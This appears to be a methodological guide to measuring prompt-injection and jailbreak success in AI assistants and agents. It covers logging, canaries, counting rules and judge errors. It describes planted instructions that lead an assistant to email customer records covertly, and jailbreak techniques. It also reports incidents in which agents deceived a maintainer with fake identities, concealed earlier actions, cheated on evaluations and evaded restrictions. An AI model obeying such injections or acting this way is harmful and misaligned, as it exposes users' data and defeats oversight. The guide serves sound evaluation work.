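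To find out whether the model would have obeyed the attacks that the filter blocked, the tester needs a separate run with the filter off and everything else the same, including the attacks, the model snapshot and the retrieved text. "Inspect only" mode can serve as this run, because the filter records its verdict but doesn't stop the model from answering. The tester then knows, for each attack, whether the filter would have blocked it and whether the model would have obeyed it, and doesn't have to guess q.

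A run in blocking mode is still worth doing because an agent whose first tool call is blocked may try another route, which an "inspect only" run would not show. Attackers may also adapt to the filter by writing milder attacks than they would for an unprotected model, so replaying those attacks with the filter off could understate how often attacks succeed without it.

#### Published results with and without safeguards

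Anthropic has published some paired results. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, gave the share of prompt injection attacks that each model resisted while operating a computer:

| Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 71% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 74% | 88% |

The safeguards cut the attack success rate against Opus 4 from 29% to 11%. The older Sonnet 3.7 did slightly better than Opus 4 when neither model had safeguards and slightly worse when both did. Gaps that small could be chance with about 600 scenarios, but they show why a table that mixes protected and unprotected models can't rank them.

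In August 2025, Anthropic reported similar figures for a version of Claude that operates a web browser. Across 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new mitigations and 11.2% with them. On a smaller set of attacks specific to browsers, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero. The mitigations included classifiers, changes to the system prompt and blocks on certain types of website, so the figures show their combined effect. A company that installed only a similar classifier should not expect the same improvement.

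These models are old now, and the percentages are no guide to current models. The format is still worth copying, especially if the report also lists what "with safeguards" includes.

### False alarms on harmless requests

A filter that blocked every request would reduce the attack success rate to zero but make the assistant useless. A report on a filter must therefore also record the false alarm rate, the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks or alters.

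A stricter threshold lowers the attack success rate but raises the false alarm rate. Google Cloud rates the risk of false positives as very low at the `HIGH` threshold, moderate at `MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE` and high at `LOW_AND_ABOVE`. It gives no percentages, so customers have to measure the rate themselves. Suppose the company's staff ask the support assistant 2,000 questions a day. If a stricter threshold lowers the attack success rate from 5% to 3% but raises the false alarm rate from 1% to 8%, the number of wrongly blocked questions rises from 20 to 160 a day. The company might reasonably reject the stricter threshold, but a report that gave only the attack success rate would make it look like a clear improvement.

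Even when a filter has a low false alarm rate, most of its blocks can be mistakes. If a system receives 2,000 questions a day and the filter catches the only real attack, a 1% false alarm rate means it also blocks about 20 harmless questions. Reviewers may then stop taking the log seriously.

The harmless test set should include requests that look suspicious. Promptfoo suggests asking how a well-known type of database attack works, for educational purposes. For the support assistant, a good test is a genuine ticket in which a customer writes "ignore my previous message and email me the new invoice". The set also needs harmless documents, because if the filter wrongly discards a printer manual, the only visible sign may be a worse answer. Testers should count the model's own refusals of harmless requests separately, since changing the filter's threshold won't fix them.

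A small sample can miss false alarms. If a filter blocks none of 300 harmless requests, the true false alarm rate could still be about 1%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. For the support assistant, that would be up to 20 blocked questions a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would have to test about 3,000 harmless requests and get no false alarms.

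The tester should also remeasure the false alarm rate whenever the filter changes. The version 3 update in July 2026 and the version 4 update in September were both meant to reduce false alarms, but Google Cloud gives no figures for either. Since 28 September, customers have also been able to try exclusion rules, which are lists of words or patterns that suppress detections the customer considers mistaken. Such a rule could fix the problem with the invoice ticket, but it could also give an attacker a phrase that helps an injection get through. The run record should therefore include the rules, and the tester should repeat the attacks after anyone adds one.

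## Recording tool calls, exposed data and the test environment

When a system can act, the most important events in a trial may never appear in the text that the employee reads. For example, if the support assistant emails the customer's record before it replies, a filter that checks the reply is too late to stop the email. The tester therefore has to examine the tool calls and whatever they changed.

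### Why the reply is poor evidence

An agent's reply may omit an action the agent took or claim success for one that failed. Suppose the planted printer guide contains an instruction to email the record and not mention it. If the assistant obeys, the employee sees only an answer about printers. In another trial, the assistant might write "I have sent the record" although the email tool returned an error. A judge who read only the replies would wrongly score the first trial as a failed attack and the second as a successful one.

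Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, looked for disagreements of this kind in joint tests by government AI bodies from eight countries and the European Commission. Human annotators read each agent's reasoning, tool calls and final output, and marked whether they were consistent. An agent that carried out a harmful task while stating that it refused would count as inconsistent. In the worst-scoring group, 84% of tasks were consistent, so about one in six had a mismatch. Most of these were probably less serious than falsely claiming to refuse, but a judge who saw only the replies would have been unlikely to find them.

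### Four stages of a tool call

The model can only request a tool call, so several things must happen before the request causes harm. A useful log records each call at four stages.

| Stage | What has happened | What to log | In the printer attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed | The model has asked for a tool | Tool name and version, full arguments, time | The model asks to email the record to an outside address |
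| Permitted | A rule, a filter or a person has allowed the call | The decision, who or what made it, the identity and permissions that the tool will use | A rule allows email to any address |
| Executed | The tool has run | The arguments it received, its result or error, any retries | The email tool returns "sent" |
| Effect confirmed | Something outside the agent has changed | The state before and after, from a source other than the tool | The mail server shows that the message left |

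The log records the arguments twice because they can change before they reach the tool. A scaffold might replace the recipient with a default address, or a filter might mask the customer's phone number. If the log held only the model's request, the tester would overstate what data left the company.

The identity matters because a tool often has wider access than the person using it. Suppose the employee can open only their own customers' records, but the assistant's database tool logs in with a service account (an account that belongs to software) and can open every customer's records. A planted instruction could then cause the assistant to open records that neither the attacker nor the employee could open themselves. An entry that gave only the employee's name would not show that the tool had this wider access.

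A log that records only executed tool calls can make a model look better behaved than it is. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models that aggressively probe a test environment, try to escape it or unexpectedly obtain internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The log would omit the blocked call, so the model would seem never to have tried. Because the task ends there, the tester also can't tell what the model would have done next.

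A tool's result is not enough to establish whether a call changed anything. A call that times out may still have gone through, and an email tool may return "sent" when the mail server has only queued the message. Many tests use simulated tools, which have no outside effect to confirm. A report on such a test should state that a success means that a call ran in a simulation.

#### One attack, four success rates

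Suppose the tester makes 200 attempts with the printer guide. The model proposes the email in 60 of them, the permission rule allows 40, the tool runs without an error in 30, and the mail server confirms that 24 messages left. The overall rate is the product of the rates at each stage:

P(effect) = P(proposed) × P(permitted | proposed) × P(executed | permitted) × P(confirmed | executed)

In this example, the success rate at the final stage is 0.30 × 0.67 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.12. A tester could report an attack success rate of 30%, 20%, 15% or 12% from the same trials, depending on which stage counts as success, from the model's behavior (30%) to the resulting damage (12%).

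Some losses between stages are more reassuring than others. If the permission rule stopped 20 emails because it forbids sending customer records outside the company, it will probably stop similar emails in future. But if the next 10 failed because the test had used up the email tool's hourly allowance, a real attacker who planted a single guide would never reach that limit. If those 10 calls had run and 80% had taken effect, like the others, the rate would have been 16%.

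An attack may need several calls, for instance one to look up a record and another to email it. Each call needs its own entry, and all the entries need the same trial number, because a tester who sees only the email can't tell where the data came from.

### What counts as exposed data

The statement "the assistant leaked data" omits what data it exposed, who received it and by which route. Whether there was a leak often depends on the recipient. An assistant that quotes a customer's record to an employee who has permission to read it exposes nothing new, but emailing the same text to a stranger is a serious breach.

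| Route | Example | Who may receive the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reply | The assistant quotes another customer's address | The employee, who may lack permission to see it |
| Tool argument | A web search query includes the customer's name | The search company |
| Link or image | A web address contains part of the record | The owner of that website |
| Shared file or ticket | The assistant pastes the record into a support ticket | Everyone who can open the ticket |
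| Stored memory | The assistant saves the record as a note | Anyone whose later conversation draws on the note |
| Error message | A failed call prints its arguments | Staff or contractors who read the error logs |

Data exposed through tool arguments is easy to miss. When the assistant searches the web for a customer's name and fault report, the search company receives both, even if the search finds nothing. A tester who classed the call as harmless because it returned no results would overlook this exposure.

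A link in the reply sends no data until a person or program opens it, but a chat window may load an image as soon as the reply appears. The log should therefore record whether a program requested the address or the address only appeared in the reply.

An agent can expose data even when no one is attacking it, and some of the harmless tasks in the joint exercise carried this risk. In one, the user asked the agent to post some tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained sensitive information such as a password. In others, the agent had to send information to a person whose name matched several contacts. Seah and colleagues found some cases hard to judge consistently, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's identity. Testers can avoid some of this inconsistency by writing down, before the first trial, which recipients may receive which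 data.

Evaluators should also count the items exposed, because a trial in which the assistant sends out a thousand records adds no more to the attack success rate than a trial in which it sends one.

### Canary values

A canary value is a unique fake secret that a tester plants to detect leaks. The tester might give the fictitious customer an account number that occurs nowhere else, then search for it in the replies, tool arguments, outgoing traffic and saved files. The secret key that Evertz and colleagues hid in system prompts worked the same way, though they searched only the model's output.

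A canary has to be hard to guess. Suppose the secret is a four-digit PIN and the model, without having seen it, writes one random four-digit number in each of 1,000 replies. The chance of at least one accidental match is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. With a random string of 20 letters and digits, the chance is negligible.

Using a different canary for each location and each trial also helps trace leaks. If the customer database, the ticket archive and the system prompt each contain their own canary, evaluators can tell where a leak began by which one appears outside. Changing the canaries for each trial lets them tell when it began, which matters if an assistant saves something to memory and exposes it a day later.

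Even well-designed canaries miss some leaks:

- The model may translate, summarise or encode the secret, so that a search for the exact text finds nothing.
- The model may expose a real fact next to the canary, such as the customer's illness, and leave the canary itself out.
- The data may leave by a route that the tester doesn't watch.

The fake data can also change the behaviour under test. A payment card filter may ignore a made-up number that fails the arithmetic check real card numbers pass, and so let through a leak it would normally stop. A model may recognise "SECRET-CANARY-001" as test data and handle it more carefully than usual. Fake data works better when it has the same format as the real data around it.

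A match is a leak only if the canary reached a recipient who should not have the data. The canary will also appear in the tool result when the assistant legitimately looks up the customer, which exposes nothing. The absence of a match is even weaker evidence, because it rules out only a verbatim leak of that value through the channels the tester searched.

### Tests that score actions

Early safety benchmarks for language models mostly scored the text that models wrote. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues released in 2024, helped shift prompt injection tests towards scoring what agents do. It gives an agent ordinary tasks in simulated applications such as email and banking, and hides an attacker's instruction in the data that the tools return. For each attack goal, a short program then checks the state of the simulated application, for example to see whether money went to the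 attacker's account, so the result usually doesn't depend on what the agent wrote.

Newer benchmarks apply the same idea in larger settings. In *ClawSafety*, for example, Wei and colleagues counted the planted secrets that an assistant gave away. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a simulation that tested for unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, in which an agent tampers with software that other people install. GPT-6 Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models.

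The end state is also an incomplete record, because an agent can reach it in a way the designers didn't intend. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. A test that checks only whether the agent obtained the hidden answer will count cheating as a skilled solution. In a prompt injection test, the same shortcut could make an attack look more capable than it is.

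#### The joint exercise on leakage and fraud

The joint exercise, the third organised by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, took this approach further by scoring the whole course of each trial. In the Singapore-led part on data leakage and fraud, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, others were harmless but led the agent to a document with an injected instruction, and the rest were the accidentally risky kind. The team adapted most of the tasks from public benchmarks, including AgentDojo, and wrote simulated tools by hand so that the same call always returned the same result.

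The larger agent passed 46% of tasks on average (33% to 57% across languages), and the smaller one passed 23% (14% to 35%). In the network's previous exercise, which tested conversation, pass rates reached about 99% for some groups of tasks. Seah and colleagues treat the gap as a sign that safety may be harder to achieve in agents, though the models and tasks also differed.

The pass rate was 23%, but the other 77% of trials did not all end in harm. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in the accidentally risky tasks, if it couldn't work the tools. Execution failures were common in harmless tasks, at about 30% in English. According to the formula for the pass rate, trials that the annotators could not assess also stayed in the total. A separate count for each outcome is much more informative than the pass rate. The French team took a step in this direction by adding a question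 about failed tool calls to the judge's instructions.

Some passes were doubtful as well. Agents sometimes copied an injected instruction, apparently treating it as ordinary text rather than a command, and a more realistic injection might have worked. In the English tests, the larger agent showed it was aware of a simulation at least twice and the smaller one at least five times. One agent filled in an application with a fake identity and then advised using "such simulations responsibly".

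The results come from a single attempt at each task for each language and model, and a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks. They also date from 2025, and the report identifies the models only by letters. That is defensible in an exercise about methods, but nobody can use the pass rates to assess a product. Letters are also easy to mix up. In the part on hacking ability, Seah and colleagues found that Model E did worse at higher temperatures and Model F did not, while AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a web summary of the same work, reverses the two models.

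Two other models served as judges and disagreed with the human annotators often enough that the network doesn't recommend them as replacements.

### What to record about the environment

The environment is everything outside the target system that it or an attacker can use during a trial. Its settings belong in the run record because a result can depend on them as much as on the model.

| Condition | What to record | How leaving it out misleads |
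| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting access | The accounts, machines and files available at the start | Extra access makes an attack look easier |
| Credentials | Each password or key within reach, and what it opens | An expired key makes the system look safer |
| Network reach | Which outside systems the agent could contact, confirmed by a test | Readers can't tell whether real people were at risk |
| Defenders | Any person or program that watches and responds | An attack succeeds that a security team might have stopped |
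| Budgets | Limits on tokens, time and steps, and why each trial ended | A low limit cuts an attack short |
| Reset | How the tester restores the environment between trials | One trial leaves something behind that helps the next |

Tests of hacking ability show the effect of these settings well because the tester has to build a whole network. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed attempt, although the designers had not planted a way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 attempts for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

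Along with the counts, AISI disclosed that it had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, with the model's safeguards against hacking switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start through extra access. The result is strong evidence of a jump in ability, but under these conditions it doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company's network.

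The test deliberately omitted safeguards and defenders, and a reader can allow for that. The setup error is harder to allow for, because the success count doesn't show how the models would have done without the extra access. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol helps a little, because if that model started with the same access, the access alone was not enough to succeed. The surest way to settle the question would be to correct the error and repeat the test.

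A success rate depends on which attempts are counted, so a report needs a record of those that went wrong. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt. Counting it as a failure would lower the rate from 100% to 92%. AISI's phrase "every completed run" is accurate, and it helps to know that only one attempt was incomplete and why. Chance adds more uncertainty than that attempt does, since 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%.

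### Budgets and broken environments

A limit on tokens or time can turn a success into a failure. GPT-6 Astra's median time to solve Zero Energy was 42.6 hours, compared with 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. With a 24-hour limit, more than half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs would have failed, while at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's would still have succeeded. A reader who didn't know about the limit would have seen a large gap in ability between two models that both solved the network every time.

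A simple calculation shows whether a token limit mattered. In the part of the joint exercise on hacking ability, which AISI led, two open models attempted 40 difficult puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and 79 mostly easier ones from Intercode, ten times each. For every attempt i, the team recorded whether it succeeded (yᵢ = 1) or not (yᵢ = 0) and how many tokens it used, tᵢ. The success rate under a lower limit L is then

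S(L) = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ × [tᵢ ≤ L]

where the bracket equals 1 if the attempt stayed within the limit and 0 otherwise. One set of logs is therefore enough to estimate the success rate for every limit below the real one.

Model E hit the limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit produced almost no additional successes, and its success rate had leveled off before one million tokens. Model E was mostly repeating itself. Model F gave up much earlier and hit the limit in 19% of its failures on the same puzzles. A log that recorded only "failed" would not have shown this difference.

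That plateau applies to those models and puzzles. In 2026, AISI reported that raising the limits on computing power changes how capable agents appear, and that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. AISI recommends trying several limits with a comparable model before the main run and choosing one above the point where more tokens stop helping. If an attack on the support assistant needs twelve steps, stopping every trial after ten would miss it.

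Faults in the environment can also stop an agent. In the Intercode tests, a keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one puzzle referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Both models failed another puzzle all ten times. In the case that the team examined, the agent couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser. The puzzles could still be solved in other ways, so a more capable model might have succeeded, but the success rates probably understate what the two agents could do. In a test of defences, the same faults would make the system look more secure than it is.

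An agent may also be able to do things that its tool list doesn't include. The team took away the agents' Python tool but left the Python software on the machine, and the agents ran it from the command line. On Intercode, token use rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. If a company switches off the assistant's email tool but leaves it a command line that can reach the mail server, an attacker may still have a way to send email. The run record therefore needs to describe what the environment permits, including software missing from the tool descriptions.

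An environment also contains traces of the people who built it. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent it had placed in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer for testing, could name the institute, infer who one of the operators was and reconstruct part of their research history. Countermeasures had not prevented this. An agent with that much information could work out that it is in a test.

### When the environment reaches real people

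Testers sometimes record the environment they intended to build, which may differ from the one they built. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes evaluations in which Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Several models then acted against real systems, apparently believing these were part of the exercise. A run record that repeated the instructions would have wrongly stated "no internet access". Before each run, testers should try to contact an outside address from inside the environment and record the result.

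AISI, by contrast, had granted internet access on purpose. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that seven models attempted 122 times in total, with the developers' safety classifiers off. In 10 of those attempts, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win the maintainer's approval, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

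The agents' actions took place between 25 and 28 July 2026. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began to review the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped all the attempts within an hour. By then, evidence had been accumulating for up to three days in records that nobody was watching as the test ran. Finding out what else had happened took hours and days of further review.

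Several details in the disclosure bear on what a tester should log:

- When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A check of the final state alone could have missed the original action, so the log has to preserve each change as it happens.
- One agent left accounts and other material online, and later agents found and used them. The attempts were therefore not independent of one another.
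- In a number of attempts, a faulty task prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. Other agents crossed the line with correct instructions, so the fault explains only part of the behaviour.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 attempts (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, in 1 of its 35 attempts (3%). The usual significance tests may not apply to this difference between the models, because they assume that attempts are independent, and material left by one agent may have prompted some of the later actions. A record of which attempts came into contact with earlier material would let readers count those attempts separately.

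The action logs also don't establish what the agents believed. AISI found mixed evidence on whether the agents understood that they were affecting the real world. It has since decided to require a justification for internet access in each evaluation, introduce monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and check that every task can be solved within the rules.

In October, Anthropic disclosed a broader set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around restrictions on what they could fetch. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases identified so far had minimal impact and were much less severe than the incidents it had disclosed in July and September. It did not name the organisations,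 partly at their request, so outsiders can't easily check that assessment.

IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form telling a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. The form reached a real recipient, regardless of what the model wrote in its final answer to the tester. Testers would learn of such a case at once if they received an alert whenever an agent submitted a form to an outside site.

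*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but also changes the test. An agent can't misuse a live website it can't reach, so a fall in unsanctioned actions after October could reflect the restriction rather than a safer model. Anyone who compares results from before and after the change needs to know the network setting for both.

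## Recording how attacks were counted and judged

Two testers can attack the support assistant under identical conditions and report very different attack success rates because they count attempts differently. Suppose the planted printer guide has a 20% chance of working each time. A tester who makes one attempt at each attack goal will report about 20%. A tester who makes ten attempts at each goal, and counts the goal as achieved if any of them works, will report about 89%. Both figures are correct, but someone who saw only the percentages would think the testers had attacked different systems.

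### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on the attack goals, the conditions the attacker works under (including the number of attempts) and the criterion for success. Two valid measurements are comparable only if these match, except for any difference the comparison is meant to test.

A report has to identify the exact list of goals used in the attacks, because some lists include harmless requests, and a high success rate on such a list partly measures how willing a model is to answer ordinary questions. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks using 160 requests labeled harmful. Even with no jailbreak, the requests succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, such as a question about how to use adult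 dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited.

### One attempt against 392

Huang and colleagues (2023) attacked Llama 2 13B Chat with two jailbreak methods. They reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an established one, GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues worked out how each number arose.

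GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when it is added to a request. After 500 search steps, the researchers generated one reply per request and judged it. Generation Exploitation varies the sampling settings and leaves the request unchanged. The researchers generated eight replies with each of 49 settings, for a total of 392 replies per request. A scoring model then picked the most promising reply, and the request counted as a success if the judge accepted that reply. The 0.89 is therefore an estimate of how often at least one of 392 replies succeeds, while the 0.31 is an estimate of how often a single reply does.

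The number of attempts could account for a gap of that size by itself. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds, and suppose the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

P(at least one success in K) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

For p = 0.01, this gives 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392. An attack that almost always fails on a single attempt can score nearly 100% if the tester repeats it often enough.

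This doesn't prove that GCG is the better method. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing that by giving GCG 392 attempts as well, each with a different string found by its search.

They also tested whether repetition alone could succeed without a jailbreak. They sent Chu and colleagues' 160 requests, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak scored 88% with about 50 attempts, and many of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their scores are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of the jailbreaks' apparent success came from repetition. A tester who reports the best of several attempts should also report the result of sending the plain requests the same number of times.

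Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found the same effect at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. When they sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B once each, none succeeded. When they sent each one 100 times, half of the requests succeeded according to the stricter of two judges, and all succeeded according to the more lenient one.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. In tests on the model Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request led DeepInception, which hides the request in a science-fiction story, by 32 percentage points. But the rewriting attack could use up to 25 replies per request, and DeepInception only one. When Nguyen and colleagues limited both to five replies, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. They also cut the rewriting attack's separate searches from five to one, so the limit on replies may not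 explain all of the reversal.

The models in these experiments are old, but the arithmetic applies to any model whose replies vary.

### Combining several attempts

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes an average success rate from the share of goals achieved at least once. Let Iᵢⱼ be 1 if attempt j at goal i succeeds and 0 if it fails, with n goals and N attempts at each:

Average rate = (1/nN) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Iᵢⱼ

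Any-success rate = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ Iᵢⱼ

The average rate does not determine the any-success rate. Suppose the average is 20% over ten attempts. If every goal has a 20% chance on each attempt, about 89% of goals will succeed at least once. If a fifth of the goals always succeed and the rest never do, the any-success rate will be 20%, however many attempts the tester makes.

Results for a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.6, fall between these extremes. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's system card for the model, which was released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate of at least one success had reached 78.6%, compared with 57.1% with safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate without safeguards would have passed 78.6%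 by the eighth attempt. The most likely reason for the slower rise is that some goals were much harder than others.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw a related effect when they raised the temperature. The average success rate for a single attempt hardly changed until the temperature was very high, but the any-success rate over 49 attempts rose. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 attempts.

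For these reasons, a tester can't calculate the risk from a persistent attacker using the average alone. The results for each goal help more. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes SABER, a method that models how the success probability varies between goals. It can, for example, use the results of 100 attempts to predict the success rate over 1,000.

A report should state its counting rule in words, because the standard labels are ambiguous. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" has several meanings in the literature.

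| Counting rule | What the tester counts | What the rate estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | Goals achieved on the only attempt | How often a one-off attack works |
| Average of N | Successful attempts, as a share of all attempts | The same, with less noise |
| Any of N | Goals achieved at least once | How often a persistent attacker gets through |
| Best single attack | Goals achieved by whichever attack does best overall | How much harm one reusable attack could do |

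The "best single attack" will usually look better than it is if the tester uses the same goals to pick it and to score it. The same is true of the best of 20 system prompts.

If the log keeps every attempt in order, readers can calculate whichever rate they need. They can't do this if the tester stopped at the first success and recorded only "achieved".

### How judge errors change the rate

Even with matching goals and attempts, two rates can differ because the judge makes more mistakes on one system than on the other. Let a be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes. A fraction a of the trials are real successes and 1 − a are real failures, so

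Expected measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that are equally vulnerable, with a true rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply the following error rates:

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
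| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected measured rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks worse only because the judge is more likely to label its replies as successful attacks. More trials would not correct this, because both measured rates would converge to the wrong values.

Real judges' error rates can vary by model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite tests in which two judges often mistook a safe reply typical of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In other results from the same tests, Claude Haiku came out safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge (attack success rates of 24% and 40%) but less safe under a ChatGPT judge (64% and 36%).

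#### Correcting for the errors

A tester who knows the two error rates can solve the equation for a:

a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction and estimates the judge's error rates from a sample that people have also labelled. In one example, a judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. If that judge reports a success rate of 30%, the corrected estimate is zero, because false positives alone would produce 30%. Even with unlimited trials, a tester would need about 200 human-labelled examples for a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points.

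The error rates have to be measured on the system under test. If a tester measured them on system B and applied them to system A, the corrected rate for A would be (0.46 − 0.30) / 0.60, or about 27%. The corrected rate for B would be 50%, so the false gap between the systems would grow from 14 percentage points to 23.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can happen with real data, using exam questions instead of attacks. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, TPR − FPR was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. The formula divides by that difference, so a small value magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Reusing one model's error rates for the other produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

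### How reliable automated judges are

The simplest judges look for refusal phrases and count any reply without one as a success. Nguyen and colleagues used such a judge on an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack's success rate was 96.0% according to this judge, but 2.7% according to a language model that assessed whether the replies were specific and convincing. The team then reviewed 50 of the replies from Vicuna and found that 31 were only translations of the request back into English.

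Language models can also be poor judges. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges with human verdicts on 596 replies. People considered about 45% of the replies harmful. Gao's results imply rates of 53% for a classifier trained for the task and 36%, 8% and 3% for three general-purpose models. These three were small models with a single untuned prompt, so a stronger judge would probably do better. Still, the spread shows that a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used.

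Gao also added a one-sentence refusal to the start of replies that the judges had correctly identified as harmful. The general-purpose models then changed their verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases, although the harmful text was still there. Judges like these would undercount successful attacks on a model that apologises and then complies.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels on replies to attacks and tested four published judges on a selection in which half the replies were harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. However, the researchers labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most plain refusals, which judges usually get right, so accuracy would be higher on an ordinary mix of replies. The result is still worrying,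 because flagged replies are the ones that make up a success rate.

False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, and its mistakes are independent, the formula for K attempts gives a reported success rate of about 98% after 392 attempts at each goal, even if no attack ever worked. Schwinn and colleagues found signs of this with Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before they corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

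#### Judging actions

Automated judges seem to do better when success is a concrete action or a narrowly defined task. In *SynChain* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, people checked 100 logs and agreed with the judge on 96. In *PISmith* (2026), which studied prompt injection, people agreed with the judge in 196 of 200 cases. In both studies, every disagreement was a case that the judge counted as a success and people did not, so the published success rates may be slightly too high.

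Testers can also make the judge's task easier. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a program first checks what the agent did and extracts any text that needs judging, such as the body of an email. A language model then answers one yes-or-no question about that text three times, and the majority answer is used. For the support assistant, a program could check whether an email went to the outside address, and a model would only need to decide whether the email's text described the customer's record.

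The judge still needs an exact criterion. *LivePI* (2026) separately records whether the agent at least took steps towards following the attacker's instructions and whether the attacker achieved the goal. If the assistant looks up the customer's record as the attacker instructed but never sends it, only the first is true.

### What to record about the judge

The run record should include:

- the judge's model, version, precision and sampling settings, in as much detail as for the target system
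- the full prompt and scoring criteria, including any examples and the threshold for success
- the material the judge saw, such as the final reply, one extracted field or the whole log
- the rule for combining votes, and for verdicts that nobody can read
- the human checks, with the number of cases, the method of choosing them and the results
- the TPR and FPR for each target system and each type of attack

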